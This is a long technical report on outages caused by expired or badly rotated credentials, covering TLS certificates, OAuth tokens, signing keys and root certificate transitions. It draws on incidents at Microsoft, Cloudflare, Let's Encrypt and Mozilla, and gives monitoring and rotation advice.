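A much larger Microsoft outage may or may not belong with these. It began at about 15:00 UTC on 31 August 2026 and affected much of Microsoft 365, the company's suite of office services. IsDown's *Users may experience issues when utilizing multiple Microsoft 365 services* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's notices, which list problems with email, Teams, file storage, security tools and the Copilot assistant. Core email delivery and search recovered on 1 September. Microsoft reported the last problems resolved at 18:24 UTC on 3 September, just over three days after the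 outage began. Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026) puts full recovery at 10:00 that day, but Microsoft was still listing problems with Outlook that afternoon.

The evidence for an expired certificate is one error message. On the first evening, Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) published a report from a reader who looked after Microsoft 365 for several customers. When he tried to change a setting, he got an error message that a certificate had expired, along with the certificate's thumbprint, a hash that identifies it. The blog's headline blamed a forgotten renewal, although its text was more cautious. Other outlets repeated the claim, and Everywan's *Six Microsoft 365 services went down together* traced it to this message.

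Microsoft's public notices do not mention an expired certificate. They preliminarily attribute the outage to "a core authentication configuration" that several services shared. The Stack's *Microsoft 365 outages run into second day* quotes a later statement in which Microsoft said a misconfiguration "may be preventing authentication components from deploying as expected" to part of its infrastructure.

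The two accounts could both be true. If one of the components that failed to deploy was a new certificate, the servers would have kept the old one until it expired, much as in 2013. But a faulty configuration could also have directed servers to an old certificate that Microsoft had already replaced. In that case the message would be accurate, but the expiry would be only a symptom. The certificate's end date, which the thumbprint does not reveal, would help to decide between these explanations. An end date just before 15:00 UTC on 31 August would be strong evidence that expiry was the trigger.

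Messageware (2026), which sells security software for email servers, called the certificate theory plausible but noted that Microsoft had never confirmed it. Suped reports that Microsoft published a post-incident report in September, but the public notices do not include its findings. The cause is not established, so this outage does not belong among those caused by expired certificates unless Microsoft's final analysis supports the theory.

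### Checking the certificate that users receive

A simple check would have caught the problems at Azure and Zendesk. A program connects to the service, reads the certificate it receives and compares the end date with today's, without using the renewal log, the files on disk or the company's certificate store. After each renewal, it should also compare the serial number with that of the newly issued certificate, because an old certificate with two weeks left would otherwise pass the date check.

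When many servers share a name, the test program has to connect to each one by its own address while requesting the public name. A single connection through a load balancer, which distributes incoming connections among the servers, might reach a server with the new certificate while another still has the old certificate. The program also has to treat certificate errors as failures, which the monitoring of the failed test sites did not do.

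An alert on the time left before a certificate expires needs a threshold that a working system never reaches. If renewal is due with a third of the lifetime left, an alert at that point would go off at every renewal, and people would learn to ignore it. A quarter of the lifetime is a reasonable threshold. For a 90-day certificate, the alert then comes with about 22 days left, after a week of failed renewal attempts, and a more urgent one can follow at seven days. For a 160-hour certificate, it comes with 40 hours left, so it has to go straight to whoever is on call, including at weekends.

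Reminders from the issuer don't reliably prevent outages. Let's Encrypt used to email users before their certificates expired, but it stopped in June 2025. It based those emails on the certificates it had issued, so an operator that had obtained a new certificate but never installed it would normally have received no warning.

This check can't reach some certificates because programs use them only with each other, as was probably the case with the certificate behind the Teams outage. For these, the program that holds the certificate should report the expiry date of the copy in its memory. The monitoring system should collect these reports and also raise an alert when one is missing.

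The alerts also have to arrive when the service is down. On the day of the Teams outage, Microsoft's status pages continued to show no problem, according to Tech Monitor. The August 2026 outage also affected the admin center, where Microsoft publishes details of incidents for its customers. Everywan, which has a commercial interest because it sells monitoring, sensibly concludes that alerts should not travel through the system they warn about. For example, a company that sends certificate warnings by email needs another way to send the warning about its mail server's certificate.

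The operator can easily test whether all this works by putting a certificate with only a few days left on a spare address, adding that address to the monitoring and seeing whether anyone gets a call.

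## Renewing tokens and replacing signing keys

A monitoring program can read a website's certificate from outside, but it can't read tokens this way, because programs keep them secret and send them only to the services they use. Tokens also need renewing far more often, in many cases every hour, and each renewal works only if the issuer's server is up.

### Four credentials that depend on each other

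Most services that issue tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account. It lets a booking app read a user's calendar, for example, without learning the user's password. The standard calls the app the client. Four credentials keep it running:

| Credential | Purpose | Usual lifetime | Who replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Goes with each request to the service | About an hour | The client, automatically |
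| Refresh token | Gets the next access token from the issuer | Hours to months | The client, or the user by signing in again |
| Client secret | Proves to the issuer which program is asking | Months to a couple of years | An administrator |
| Signing key | Lets the issuer sign tokens that checkers can verify | No standard end date | The issuer |

Access tokens are short-lived because services often accept them without checking with the issuer, so a stolen token works until it expires. The British Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* limits its developers' access tokens to an hour for this reason. A refresh token is sent only to the issuer, which can check its records and refuse to issue a new access token.

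A program that acts on its own behalf rather than a user's normally has no refresh token. It sends its client secret to the issuer whenever it needs a new access token.

### How a system that renews every hour stops on day 90

Suppose a user connects a reporting tool to an account at 09:00 on 1 January 2027. Access tokens last one hour, the refresh token lasts 90 days, and the tool renews its access token every 55 minutes.

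1. At 09:00 on 1 January, the issuer sends an access token valid until 10:00 and a refresh token valid until 09:00 on 1 April.
2. At 09:55, the tool sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets an access token valid until 10:55.
3. It repeats this every 55 minutes. The renewal at 08:40 on 1 April is the 2,356th in a row to succeed.
4. At 09:35, the issuer refuses the next request because the refresh token expired at 09:00.
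5. At 09:40, the last access token expires and the tool stops.

A dashboard of renewals would have shown a perfect record until five minutes before the end.

Not every 90-day refresh token leads to this. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* also gives 90 days as the default lifetime for most applications, but each use returns a new refresh token, so a client that saves the new one can keep working. A client that doesn't save it may still work for a long time. According to a reply in *Zoom Refresh token invalidated when there is a timeout*, a thread on Zoom's developer forum, a Zoom refresh token works repeatedly until it is 90 days old, so a programmer who forgot to save the replacements would see no error for three months.

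The user's permission may also have its own end date. Watson (2026) stresses in the draft standard *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* that a refresh token cannot extend that permission. In Watson's example, the user grants access for ten days, and the client must use its refresh token at least every seven. A renewal on day 2 returns a refresh token good for seven more days, but one on day 7 returns a token good for only three. The client loses access on day 10 however often it renews. Microsoft's *Configure tokens* describes a similar limit, which administrators can set to make the user sign in again even if the newest refresh token is still valid.

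A client may have no way to know when its refresh token or the user's permission will expire, because OAuth 2.0 has a lifetime field only for the access token. Watson proposes adding fields for the other two. Until issuers adopt them, operators have to find the limits in the documentation or the issuer's settings. Coalesce's *An error occurred refreshing your OAuth refresh_token*, a help page for a data tool, covers sign-ins to the Snowflake database service that expire every 90 days under the sample configuration. Users get the same error message if someone has disabled their account or changed their password, so they can't tell from the message alone that their sign-in has expired.

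### Outages from expired secrets and tokens

GitHub (2025) reported a 58-hour incident, beginning at 07:00 UTC on 29 March 2025, in which users could not unsubscribe from marketing emails because credentials for an internal service had expired. Two days later another credential expired, and for nearly ten hours nobody could submit the forms for ebooks and events. GitHub did not specify what kind of credentials they were. It had automated alerts for upcoming expiry dates, but because of a bug in them, staff discovered each problem only after the credential had expired. When an alert misses one expiry, manually checking everything else it covers could prevent another outage.

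An expired client secret can disrupt a service in several regions at once. On 3 April 2026, Xink, which manages email signatures for companies, lost its connection to Microsoft Entra ID, the sign-in service formerly called Azure Active Directory. Xink's *Azure AD integration error* (2026) lists all five of its data-centre regions as affected: the US, the EU, Canada, the UK and Australia. Xink had installed a new secret by 04:45 Central European time and closed the incident at 11:44, but did not publish when the errors began.

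Symantec VIP, a service for confirming sign-ins, had a similar problem on 12 January 2026, even though its operators had renewed the secret. According to Broadcom's *User authentication issue using MS EntraID and Symantec VIP* (2026), the new secret reached one region but not the other. Broadcom did not say how long the outage lasted or how many users it affected.

Tokens can also expire because the issuer is down. In January 2026 the documentation company Redocly twice lost the servers that schedule its programs, for about three hours each time. Redocly's *Incident postmortem* (2026) reports that some customers' sites failed again after the recovery because the tokens its services use with each other had expired while the server needed to renew them was unavailable. Engineers had to renew the tokens by hand.

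On 28 August 2025, a slow database disrupted sign-ins at OpenAI (2025) for 64 minutes. About 69% of users trying to log in or sign up failed, and a small fraction of those already logged in may have been logged out because their tokens could not be refreshed. As part of the repair, engineers made access tokens last longer so that fewer clients would need new ones. If an issuer of one-hour tokens went down completely for 64 minutes, every client would stop, no matter when in a token's life it normally renewed.

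### AI agents that lose their sign-in during a task

An AI agent that works for hours or days may still be running when its sign-in expires. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Agent ACP live process returns sign-in prompt as assistant content*, the company behind the AI coding tool confirmed a bug in how its software handled this. The server correctly returned an error, but another layer of the software turned the error into ordinary text from the agent and marked the turn as a success. A program supervising the agent could then treat the sign-in request as the result of the agent's work.

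Other reports come from single users. In *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers*, a user wrote that the log showed a successful refresh every five minutes, but the agent's tools kept using the expired token. In *Claude integration in Xcode 26.4 results in 401 after some time*, another user found that Anthropic's Claude stopped working in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, after about a day. Restarting Xcode did not help, but signing out and in again did.

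The web host mittwald advises users to sign in again, try a call that only reads data, and then resume from the failed step. Its *Re-auth Troubleshooting and Recovery* instructs the agent not to repeat completed steps, which could otherwise send an email or charge a card twice.

### Azure Active Directory removed a key that was still in use

A service can also fail when someone replaces a key badly, even if no credential has expired. The largest documented case began in Azure Active Directory at about 19:00 UTC on 15 March 2021. Programs that check its tokens download a list of trusted public keys and reject any token whose signing key is not on the list.

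In *Notification*, Turscak (2021) posted Microsoft's preliminary analysis. An automated system regularly removed keys no longer needed. Staff had marked one key "retain" because a complicated migration between clouds still depended on it, but a bug made the system ignore the mark and remove the key. As applications picked up the new list of keys, they stopped trusting tokens signed with the removed key, and users lost access to Teams, Office, Xbox Live and many other services.

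Microsoft restored the list at 21:05, but the outage continued because each application kept its own copy and had to fetch the corrected one, which some did much sooner than others. Microsoft had to force parts of Azure Storage to refresh, and declared the incident over at 09:25 the next morning, more than 14 hours after it began. Other companies' customers were also affected. Snowflake's *Multiple AZURE Regions* (2021) reports that the company's sign-in problems ended at 03:43 Pacific time (10:43 UTC).

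Microsoft had been building a backup sign-in system, but it could only issue tokens, and in this outage the systems that check tokens were rejecting them. The company was also adding safeguards to key changes in two phases. The first covered adding keys, and the second, due in mid-2021, covered removing them. The opposite order might have been better, because removing a key invalidates every token it signed, while adding one is fairly harmless.

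Using a new key too early causes the reverse problem. On 8 January 2026, the sign-in provider Logto began signing tokens with a new key while some clients still had an old copy of its key list. Those clients rejected the new tokens, and sign-ins failed for about an hour. According to Logto's *Postmortem* (2026), the company had mistakenly left caching of the list on for one of its domains. Logto cleared the cached copies and went back to the previous key.

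After such an outage, an operator may be tempted to stop replacing keys. Microsoft stopped replacing them for its consumer accounts in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to replacing keys by hand. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) does not identify that outage. The outage may not have been the one in March 2021, which Microsoft blamed on an automated system.

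Microsoft had no alert for old signing keys in its consumer system. In 2023, hackers that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen key from 2016 to forge tokens. A second flaw let the tokens work on business email too, and the hackers got into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. Short token lifetimes don't prevent this, since anyone with the signing key can make a new token with any expiry date.

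### Cloudflare deleted the old credentials first

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, replaces the credentials of its R2 storage service regularly. R2's gateway receives customers' requests and uses an ID and a key pair to reach the storage behind it. On 21 March 2025, every attempt to write to R2 failed for 1 hour and 7 minutes, as did about 35% of attempts to read. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, gives the timeline in UTC:

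| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:49 | Engineers create new credentials and keep the old ones |
| 20:19 | They deploy the new ones but leave out the setting that selects the live system, so the credentials go to a development copy |
| 20:37 | They delete the old credentials |
| 21:38 | Requests begin to fail |
| 22:30 | They deploy another new set, again to the wrong place |
| 22:36 | They find the mistake in the live system's release history |
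| 22:45 | They deploy to the live system and service recovers |

The deletion had no visible effect for an hour because it spread slowly through the storage system. The decline was also gradual, so engineers first suspected that the new credentials were not spreading properly. The outage also affected other Cloudflare products that depend on R2. Live video went down, and the share of stored images delivered successfully fell to about 25%.

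Cloudflare's procedure put monitoring last, after the deletion of the old credentials, but watching the usual dashboards before the deletion would not have helped. Everything looked healthy between 20:19 and 20:37 because the live gateway was still using the old credentials. Cloudflare now records the last characters of the credential ID with each request, and its engineers must see the new ID in the storage system's logs before they delete the old one.

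### The safe order of replacement

To replace a client secret or an access key without an outage, the operator has to let the old and new ones overlap. Cristian Ilac of Amazon Web Services (AWS) set out much the same order on the company's security blog. With Cloudflare's check added, it runs:

1. Issue the new credential and leave the old one working.
2. Deploy the new one to every program that uses the old one.
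3. Confirm from the logs of the service that accepts the credential that requests arrive with the new ID and that none still arrive with the old.
4. Deactivate the old credential without deleting it, and check that everything still works.
5. Delete it.

Deactivation is useful because the operator can undo it quickly. The wait before deletion has to be longer than the deactivation takes to spread, which could be more than an hour in a system like Cloudflare's. It also has to be long enough for the least frequent user of the credential to try it. If a billing program runs once a month, a week of clean logs is weak evidence that nothing still needs the old credential. For a secret with an end date, the whole overlap has to end before that date, so the work may need to start five or six weeks ahead.

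When replacing a signing key, the issuer has to wait twice, first for checkers to update their copies of the public key list and then for tokens signed with the old key to expire. Suppose checkers keep the list for up to 24 hours and tokens last one hour. The issuer adds the new public key to the list at 09:00 on Monday but continues to sign with the old key. By 09:00 on Tuesday every checker should have the new list, and the issuer starts signing with the new key. The last token signed with the old key expires at 10:00, and after a few minutes' leeway for inaccurate clocks the issuer can remove the old public key from the list. In practice it should wait longer, because some applications keep their copies too long. If the old key also signed 90-day refresh tokens, its public key has to stay on the list for 90 days after the switch.

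Refresh tokens can need an overlap too. Some issuers cancel the old token as soon as they send its replacement, so a client that never receives the reply has no working refresh token. The health-device maker Withings used to do this, but according to its *Improving the refresh token expiration*, the old token now remains valid until the client uses the new access token, or for eight hours.

Two copies of the same program can also cause an outage by trying to refresh the same token at once. *How Do You Fix an OAuth Token-Refresh Race Condition?* (Abbas, 2026) describes an AI support agent from the company Macha that stopped answering one customer's tickets. Two messages had arrived milliseconds apart, and both triggered a refresh with the same single-use token. Macha's software now locks out other processes and rereads the stored credentials before it refreshes.

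An overlap is the wrong choice if someone has stolen the old credential, because the thief can use it until the overlap ends. The operator instead has to cancel the old credential at once and accept some disruption.

### What to measure when no scan can see the token

The program that holds a token has to report on it, as with a certificate that no scan can reach, but must never write the token itself to a log. It should report when its current access token expires, when it last renewed successfully, and when its refresh token and the user's permission end. If the issuer doesn't supply those last two dates, the program can calculate them from the sign-in time and the documented limits.

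Each of these dates needs a different alert. Nobody has time to act when an access token has five minutes left, so the program should renew it earlier, retry automatically and raise an alert after several failures in a row. When a user's permission is due to end, the warning should come weeks ahead, because a person has to sign in again and may be on holiday. For client secrets, the monitoring system should read the expiry dates from the issuer's records, and each region should report the ID of the secret it is using. These checks would have exposed the mismatch at Symantec VIP before the old secret expired.

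The monitoring system should confirm that the new token is in use by regularly making a harmless request through the same path as the real work. It should check the content of the response, because a sign-in prompt can come with a success code, as it did at Cursor.

The issuer needs to count how many tokens in use depend on each signing key, and block the removal of a key until its count reaches zero. It should also raise an alert when a key passes its planned age. With a one-year limit, Microsoft would have received an alert about its 2016 key about six years before the hackers used it.

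## Updating the machines that check certificates

A website can renew its certificate on time and still fail for some of its visitors. Each visitor's device has to link that certificate to a root certificate in its own store, and roots expire too. In September 2021, two certificates near the top of Let's Encrypt's chain of trust expired. According to the security researcher Scott Helme, an old version of R3, the intermediate that signed websites' certificates, expired at 19:21:40 UTC on 29 September, and a root called DST Root CA X3 expired at 14:01:15 UTC on 30 September. R3's expiry affected servers that were sending an outdated file, while the root's expiry mostly affected outdated software on the machines checking certificates.

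### Cross-signing

DST Root CA X3 belonged to another company, IdenTrust. Let's Encrypt needed it because no device has a new certificate authority's root at first. Hoffman-Andrews (2020), writing for Let's Encrypt, explained in *Standing on Our Own Two Feet* that operating systems and browsers can take years to accept a new root, and that people take even longer to install the versions that include it. A new authority therefore often asks an established one for a cross-signature.

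Cross-signing works because two issuers can each certify the same name and public key. Let's Encrypt had two certificates for its R3 key, one signed by IdenTrust and the other by Let's Encrypt's own root, ISRG Root X1. Either could link a website's certificate to a root, so a device needed only one of the two roots.

By 2020 the main platforms had included ISRG Root X1 for years, and Let's Encrypt wanted to stop relying on IdenTrust. But about a third of Android devices still ran versions before 7.1.1, which lacked the new root. Many would never get a newer version, because the manufacturer and the mobile carrier each have to adapt every Android update and often don't. Large sites told Let's Encrypt that these devices made up about 1–5% of their traffic. Hoffman-Andrews thought another cross-signature was unlikely, since an authority that gives one becomes responsible for everything the other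 authority does.

Six weeks later, IdenTrust agreed to a cross-signature after all (Aas and Gable, 2020, *Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates*). DST Root CA X3 would sign ISRG Root X1 itself, and the signature would last three years, well past the old root's end date. This was possible because Android deliberately ignores the end dates of the roots in its store, so an old phone would go on accepting a chain that ended in an expired root.

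Let's Encrypt listed the chains in the forum notice announcing the change. Each arrow below points from an issuer to the certificate it signed.

| When Let's Encrypt supplied it | Chain |
|---|---|
| By default until 3 May 2021 | Website ← R3 ← DST Root CA X3 |
| By default from 4 May 2021 | Website ← R3 ← ISRG Root X1 ← DST Root CA X3 |
| On request, before and after | Website ← R3 ← ISRG Root X1 |

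### Servers that kept sending the old R3

When the old R3 intermediate certificate expired on 29 September, people soon reported failures because many servers were still sending it with their new website certificates. The expiry should have affected nobody. Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted 90 days, so every certificate issued before 4 May had expired by 2 August, and its replacement had come with the new chain. Helme tweeted a warning five minutes before the expiry but expected nothing to happen.

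Helme could explain only some of these cases. Microsoft's web server, IIS, apparently kept using the old R3 until somebody restarted the server. Let's Encrypt (2023) later listed mistakes it had seen in programs that renew certificates. Some never download the chain and send only the website's own certificate. Others send a chain written into their code, and others download the chain only with the first certificate. Either of the last two mistakes could produce the mismatch that Helme saw.

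The mistake stayed hidden because the old R3 certificate contained the right key. When Let's Encrypt replaced its previous intermediate with R3 in December 2020, the key changed, so most programs would have rejected a server that installed its next certificate but kept the old intermediate. In May 2021 only the signature on R3 changed, so the outdated file kept working for almost five months before failing everywhere in the same second.

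A few browsers could get around the problem. Helme's copy of Chrome on Windows 10 found the newer R3 and loaded the page, but most programs could not. The error message made it look as if the website's own certificate had expired, and people on social media mistakenly told many organisations that it had. Renewing the certificate usually fixed the problem anyway, because a fresh chain came with it. The extra renewals slowed Let's Encrypt a little but did not stop it.

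### How OpenSSL 1.0.2 missed a valid path

The next day's failures were harder to repair. Many servers and devices make their encrypted connections with OpenSSL, a free software library. Its version 1.0.2 rejected Let's Encrypt sites even on machines that held ISRG Root X1. Suppose that such a machine had both roots in its store and connected to a site at 15:00 UTC on 30 September. From the explanation that OpenSSL published, the check went as follows:

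1. The server sent three certificates: the website's own, R3, and the version of ISRG Root X1 with IdenTrust's signature.
2. OpenSSL looked for the issuer of the website's certificate and found R3 among the files from the server.
3. It looked for the issuer of R3, which was ISRG Root X1. The machine had its own copy of that root, with years left to run, and the search could have ended there. But version 1.0.2 searches the server's files first, so it took the cross-signed version.
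4. It looked for the issuer of that version and found DST Root CA X3 in the machine's store. The chain was now complete.
5. It checked the dates, found that DST Root CA X3 had expired an hour earlier, and refused the connection. It did not go back to step 3 to try the other copy.

At 14:00 the same steps would have ended in a working connection.

OpenSSL 1.1.0 and later versions search the machine's own store first, so they reach ISRG Root X1 in step 3 and stop. Version 1.1.0 had been available for more than four years when Let's Encrypt warned about the fault in early 2021. Let's Encrypt also listed LibreSSL before version 3.2.0 and GnuTLS before 3.6.14 as having the fault.

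OpenSSL suggested three remedies. The simplest was to delete the expired root from the machine's store, a rare case in which a checker accepts more websites after losing a root. A programmer could also turn on a setting that makes version 1.0.2 search its own store first, but most applications gave their users no way to do so. The third remedy was for the website to send the short chain, which would have cut off the old Android phones. No single chain suited every old device:

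| Checker, after 30 September 2021 | Long chain (the default) | Short chain |
|---|---|---|
| Current browsers | Works | Works |
| Most Android versions before 7.1.1 | Works | Fails |
| OpenSSL 1.0.2 with both roots in its store | Fails | Works |
| Other devices without ISRG Root X1, such as the iPhone 4 | Fails | Fails |

Let's Encrypt made the long chain the default because it expected that chain to serve the most people. Böck (2021), in *Expiration of DST Root CA causes problems with Let's Encrypt certificates*, concluded that none of the problems were Let's Encrypt's fault and blamed software bugs and badly configured servers. That is fair about the bugs, but Let's Encrypt knew months ahead that its default would make machines with old OpenSSL fail, and it accepted this to keep Android phones working. This was probably the right choice, since a third of Android devices were at stake.

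### Google, Microsoft and other companies on 30 September

The first major problem that Helme saw widely reported was in Google Cloud Monitoring, which customers use to check that their websites are up. It showed every server with a Let's Encrypt certificate as down. Then Azure Application Gateway, a Microsoft product that passes visitors' requests on to a company's servers, stopped connecting to servers with these certificates. According to Helme, both problems caused outages. The outside checks recommended earlier can also raise alarms about healthy sites if the monitoring software is out of date, because it checks certificates like any other client.

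Helme's list for that day also includes Shopify, Xero, Heroku, Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and Amazon Web Services. SecurityWeek's *Expired Let's Encrypt Root Certificate Causes Problems for Many Companies* says that not all the companies Helme named had confirmed a problem, and that some of the faults seemed to lie with their suppliers. Repairs took more work than on the day before, because an operator could fix an old R3 by replacing a file on the server, but an old OpenSSL needed a software update or new firmware on the checking machine, which often belonged to someone else.

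Helme thought the transition "went really quite well", largely because of the new cross-signature. The number of Android phones that kept working supports this. Helme had expected trouble mainly with old devices that no longer got updates. Instead, the latest iPhones and Macs had problems with servers that sent the old R3, and cloud products from two of the largest technology companies could not validate the new chain.

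### AddTrust and a year of warnings

Let's Encrypt had announced the expiry almost a year in advance. On its page *DST Root CA X3 Expiration (September 2021)*, it told most website owners to do nothing. Anyone whose service answered requests from other programs or from small connected devices had to make sure that those clients had ISRG Root X1 and, if they used OpenSSL, version 1.1.0 or later. The warning was accurate, but it went mainly to people who ran websites. Many of the programs that failed were on machines owned by other people, who had no reason to read the announcements if they had never heard of Let's Encrypt.

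An outage had already shown the fault 16 months earlier. The AddTrust External CA Root, which dated from 2000, expired at 10:48:38 UTC on 30 May 2020. It had cross-signed USERTrust, a newer root of the certificate authority Sectigo. *Fixing the Breakage from the AddTrust External CA Root Expiration* (Ayer, 2020) described the problem the same day. When a server still sent the cross-signed certificate, OpenSSL 1.0.x and GnuTLS followed it to the expired root, even if they also had USERTrust in their store. Böck noted in a newsletter that browsers were largely unaffected. Sectigo pointed out that the expiry date had been public for twenty years, and said it had kept supporting the old root for old systems.

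Customers of Ayer's company SSLMate, which supplies certificates, had no trouble. Ayer had anticipated the problem and dropped AddTrust from the chain more than a year before the root expired. SSLMate's certificates lasted at most a year, so every customer had received the shorter chain by then. Other operators had to delete one certificate from the set their servers sent, which Red Hat also recommended as the fix that worked across platforms. In 2021, the equivalent repair would have cut off the old Android phones. Let's Encrypt had cited the AddTrust outage as a precedent in its warning, but many machines still had the old software when DST Root CA X3 expired.

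Newer software has not fully solved the problem. For *Chaos in the Chain*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected certificate chains from the million most popular websites in March 2024. About 2.9% of the sites sent chains that broke the rules, mostly because certificates were missing or in the wrong order, and 29 chains still contained expired cross-signed certificates. The researchers also tested four browsers and four libraries. On one Taiwanese government site, OpenSSL 3.0.2 and GnuTLS 3.7.3 followed a path to a root they did not trust, although the server had also supplied a good path. The library built into Windows went back and found the good path. OpenSSL now checks its own store first, which protects it against a repeat of the 2021 failure, but apparently it still can't try a second path when the first one fails. This was only one site, but the number could rise when the next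 widely used root expires.

### Chrome's removal of a DigiCert root

Browser makers also remove roots that have not expired. On 15 April 2026, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting the first-generation roots of DigiCert, a large certificate authority. According to an incident notice from Microsoft (2026), some people using Chrome then had trouble with Microsoft 365 for almost 17 hours, from 19:00 UTC that day until 11:56 UTC the next. Parts of the admin center failed to load, and some users could not open Excel or PowerPoint files in the browser. The problem affected only Chrome 147, then the latest version. Microsoft's Edge browser and the desktop programs still worked.

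No certificate had expired, but Microsoft had made a familiar mistake in its preparation. It had moved most of its services to other roots and missed what it called "a small number". It had had three years to finish the move, because DigiCert had begun issuing from its second-generation roots by default on 8 March 2023 and had published the date on which the old ones would stop being trusted.

Even after the outage, Microsoft did not find all the remaining certificates. On 16 April, Microsoft (2026) told customers in a separate notice that it had already moved its 365 services to newer roots. Five weeks later, Böck (2026) reported in *Microsoft MX servers use certificate chaining to obsolete DigiCert Global Root CA* that a mail server for Outlook.com was still using a certificate under the withdrawn root. When a domain requires senders to verify the receiving mail server, a sender without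 the old root can't deliver the message. Böck had heard from one person with the problem. Searching every server for the name of the old root would probably have found these certificates, since the name appears in the chain that each server sends.

Moving too early would have caused failures as well. Microsoft's *Trust DigiCert Global Root G2 Certificate Authority to Avoid Exchange Online Email* (2026) told organisations in January to make sure their mail systems held the second-generation root. Windows normally updates its list of roots automatically, but old versions of Java, some mail appliances and machines on isolated networks do not. Microsoft moved the deadline from 30 April to 15 March after learning that some email providers might drop the old root in mid-April. On 16 March, Microsoft republished its package of roots because the first version lacked required information, and asked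 everyone who had installed that version to start again.

A server can safely switch to a new root certificate only after all its clients have it and before any of them removes the old one. Microsoft's first deadline for its mail customers, 30 April, left no time for the switch because providers might drop the old root two weeks earlier. The 15 March deadline left a month, but the faulty package used up part of it.

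The usual expiry alerts don't warn of a root's withdrawal, because the date is in the browser makers' plans, not in the certificate, and it can change. In July 2025, DigiCert listed 15 April 2029 as the date when trust in its second-generation root would end. By October 2026, it was telling customers that Chrome would drop that root on 15 September 2027, 19 months earlier, because Google had decided to accept at most two active roots from each authority. An operator's list of certificates should therefore include each public certificate's root and the date when each major browser will stop accepting that root, and somebody should recheck those dates every few months.

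DigiCert also plans to replace its intermediate certificates about once a year from October 2027. A server that keeps an old intermediate file could then fail every year.

### How to replace a root

The best-measured example of such a change comes from the domain name system. Servers called resolvers look up internet addresses for users, and many of them check signatures on the answers. To do this, they need a copy of one public key at the top of the system, much as a browser needs a root certificate. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes how the operators replaced this key.

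The operators of the DNS root published its new key in January 2025, 21 months before they began to depend on it. A resolver that sees the new key for 30 days, with a valid signature from the old one, can add it to its trusted keys automatically. Some resolvers report which keys they hold, and after about 500 days, more than 95% of these had the new key.

The reports had mattered more in the previous change, planned for October 2017. They were unreliable, and some resolvers seemed to report keys that had never existed, but they raised enough doubt that the operators waited a year and used the time to contact software developers who had forgotten to add the new key. The latest change happened on schedule on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from the company that runs Japan's ".jp" domain, relays ICANN's announcement that some systems were affected and that the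 old key will be revoked on 11 January 2027. Until then, the old key remains available in case something goes wrong.

Website certificates need more work, because browsers don't report which roots they hold. The replacement can go in this order:

1. **Publish the new root years before anyone needs it.** Let's Encrypt created its next two roots in September 2025, had its existing roots cross-sign them, and prepared to submit them to browser makers, according to Gable (2025), in *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates*. It began with test certificates before using the new hierarchy for real ones. A company that makes devices should put the new root into the next firmware release, even if the old one has ten years left.
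2. **Measure how many checkers hold it.** Let's Encrypt estimated this from the share of Android devices on each version. A website can measure its own visitors by adding two tiny images to a page, one from an address under the old root and one from an address under the new root alone. If 100,000 visitors load the first image and 98,700 load the second, about 1.3% probably lack the new root. Programs that call the service directly won't load images, so their owners have to try a test address.
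3. **Test with old clients.** The operator should collect the oldest software that its users still have and try each version against each chain, with the client's clock set to a day after the old root expires. With the clock at today's date, OpenSSL 1.0.2 would have passed right up to the last minute. To prepare for a withdrawal, the tester removes the old root from the client's store instead, and also tries the next version of Chrome before its release.
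4. **Keep an alternative chain, and check that too.** Let's Encrypt planned to make its new hierarchy the default on 13 May 2026. Five days before, it found that the cross-signed certificates lacked a required field stating that they were for identifying servers. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) reports that it stopped issuing certificates until it had blocked the faulty path. A connection test can easily miss a fault like this, so somebody also has to compare the certificates with the browser makers' rules.
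5. **Withdraw the old chain in stages.** When the extra three years for old Android phones were running out, 93.9% of Android devices held the new root. On 8 February 2024, Let's Encrypt made the short chain the default but still supplied the long one on request. It planned to stop supplying the long one on 6 June, 116 days before the cross-signature expired on 30 September. Any site that lost visitors in the spring could switch back while its owner looked for a better answer. The last gap was longer than the 90-day life of a certificate, so every site that renewed properly would have the short chain before the end.
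6. **Look at the chain that servers actually send.** A Windows server may choose its own. Certify The Web, which makes software for renewing certificates on Windows, warns that a server that trusts the new Let's Encrypt roots will start using them in the chain it sends. This could leave out the cross-signature that older visitors still need.

Some devices will never get an update. On old Android phones, people could install Firefox, which comes with its own list of roots, but they can't do that on a thermostat or a card reader. DigiCert advises manufacturers to stop using publicly trusted certificates for devices that don't need to work with browsers. A manufacturer with its own private root can set it to expire after the last device is likely to have gone out of use, and no browser maker can withdraw that root early. However, the manufacturer has to protect the root's private key until then,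 because a device that can't receive a new root also can't be updated to reject one whose key has been stolen.

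## Deciding what a missed renewal stops and how to restart

Someone has to decide what stops working when a credential expires, and Apple has decided this differently for different certificates. According to Apple's *Certificates overview*, when the certificate behind a company's in-house iPhone apps expires, its staff can no longer run them. When the certificate behind a Wallet pass expires, passes already on people's phones keep working, but the company can't issue new passes or update old ones. If Apple revokes that certificate, existing passes also stop working properly.

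A designer has five main options for what a system does at expiry: stop everything, refuse new work but finish work in progress, keep running without updates, allow a grace period with warnings, or ignore the expiry.

### Stop everything

Stopping everything makes sense when accepting a bad credential would do more harm than an outage. But one expired credential can then disable many things that were working properly.

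Firefox users can install small programs called add-ons, for example to block advertisements. Since 2015 Firefox has accepted only signed add-ons, because malicious ones had been a serious problem. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), each of the more than 15,000 add-ons had its own certificate, but one intermediate certificate had signed nearly all of those certificates. When it expired early on 4 May 2019 UTC, Firefox began disabling add-ons for millions of people. Mooney wrote in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* (2019) that for many users "the internet was broken".

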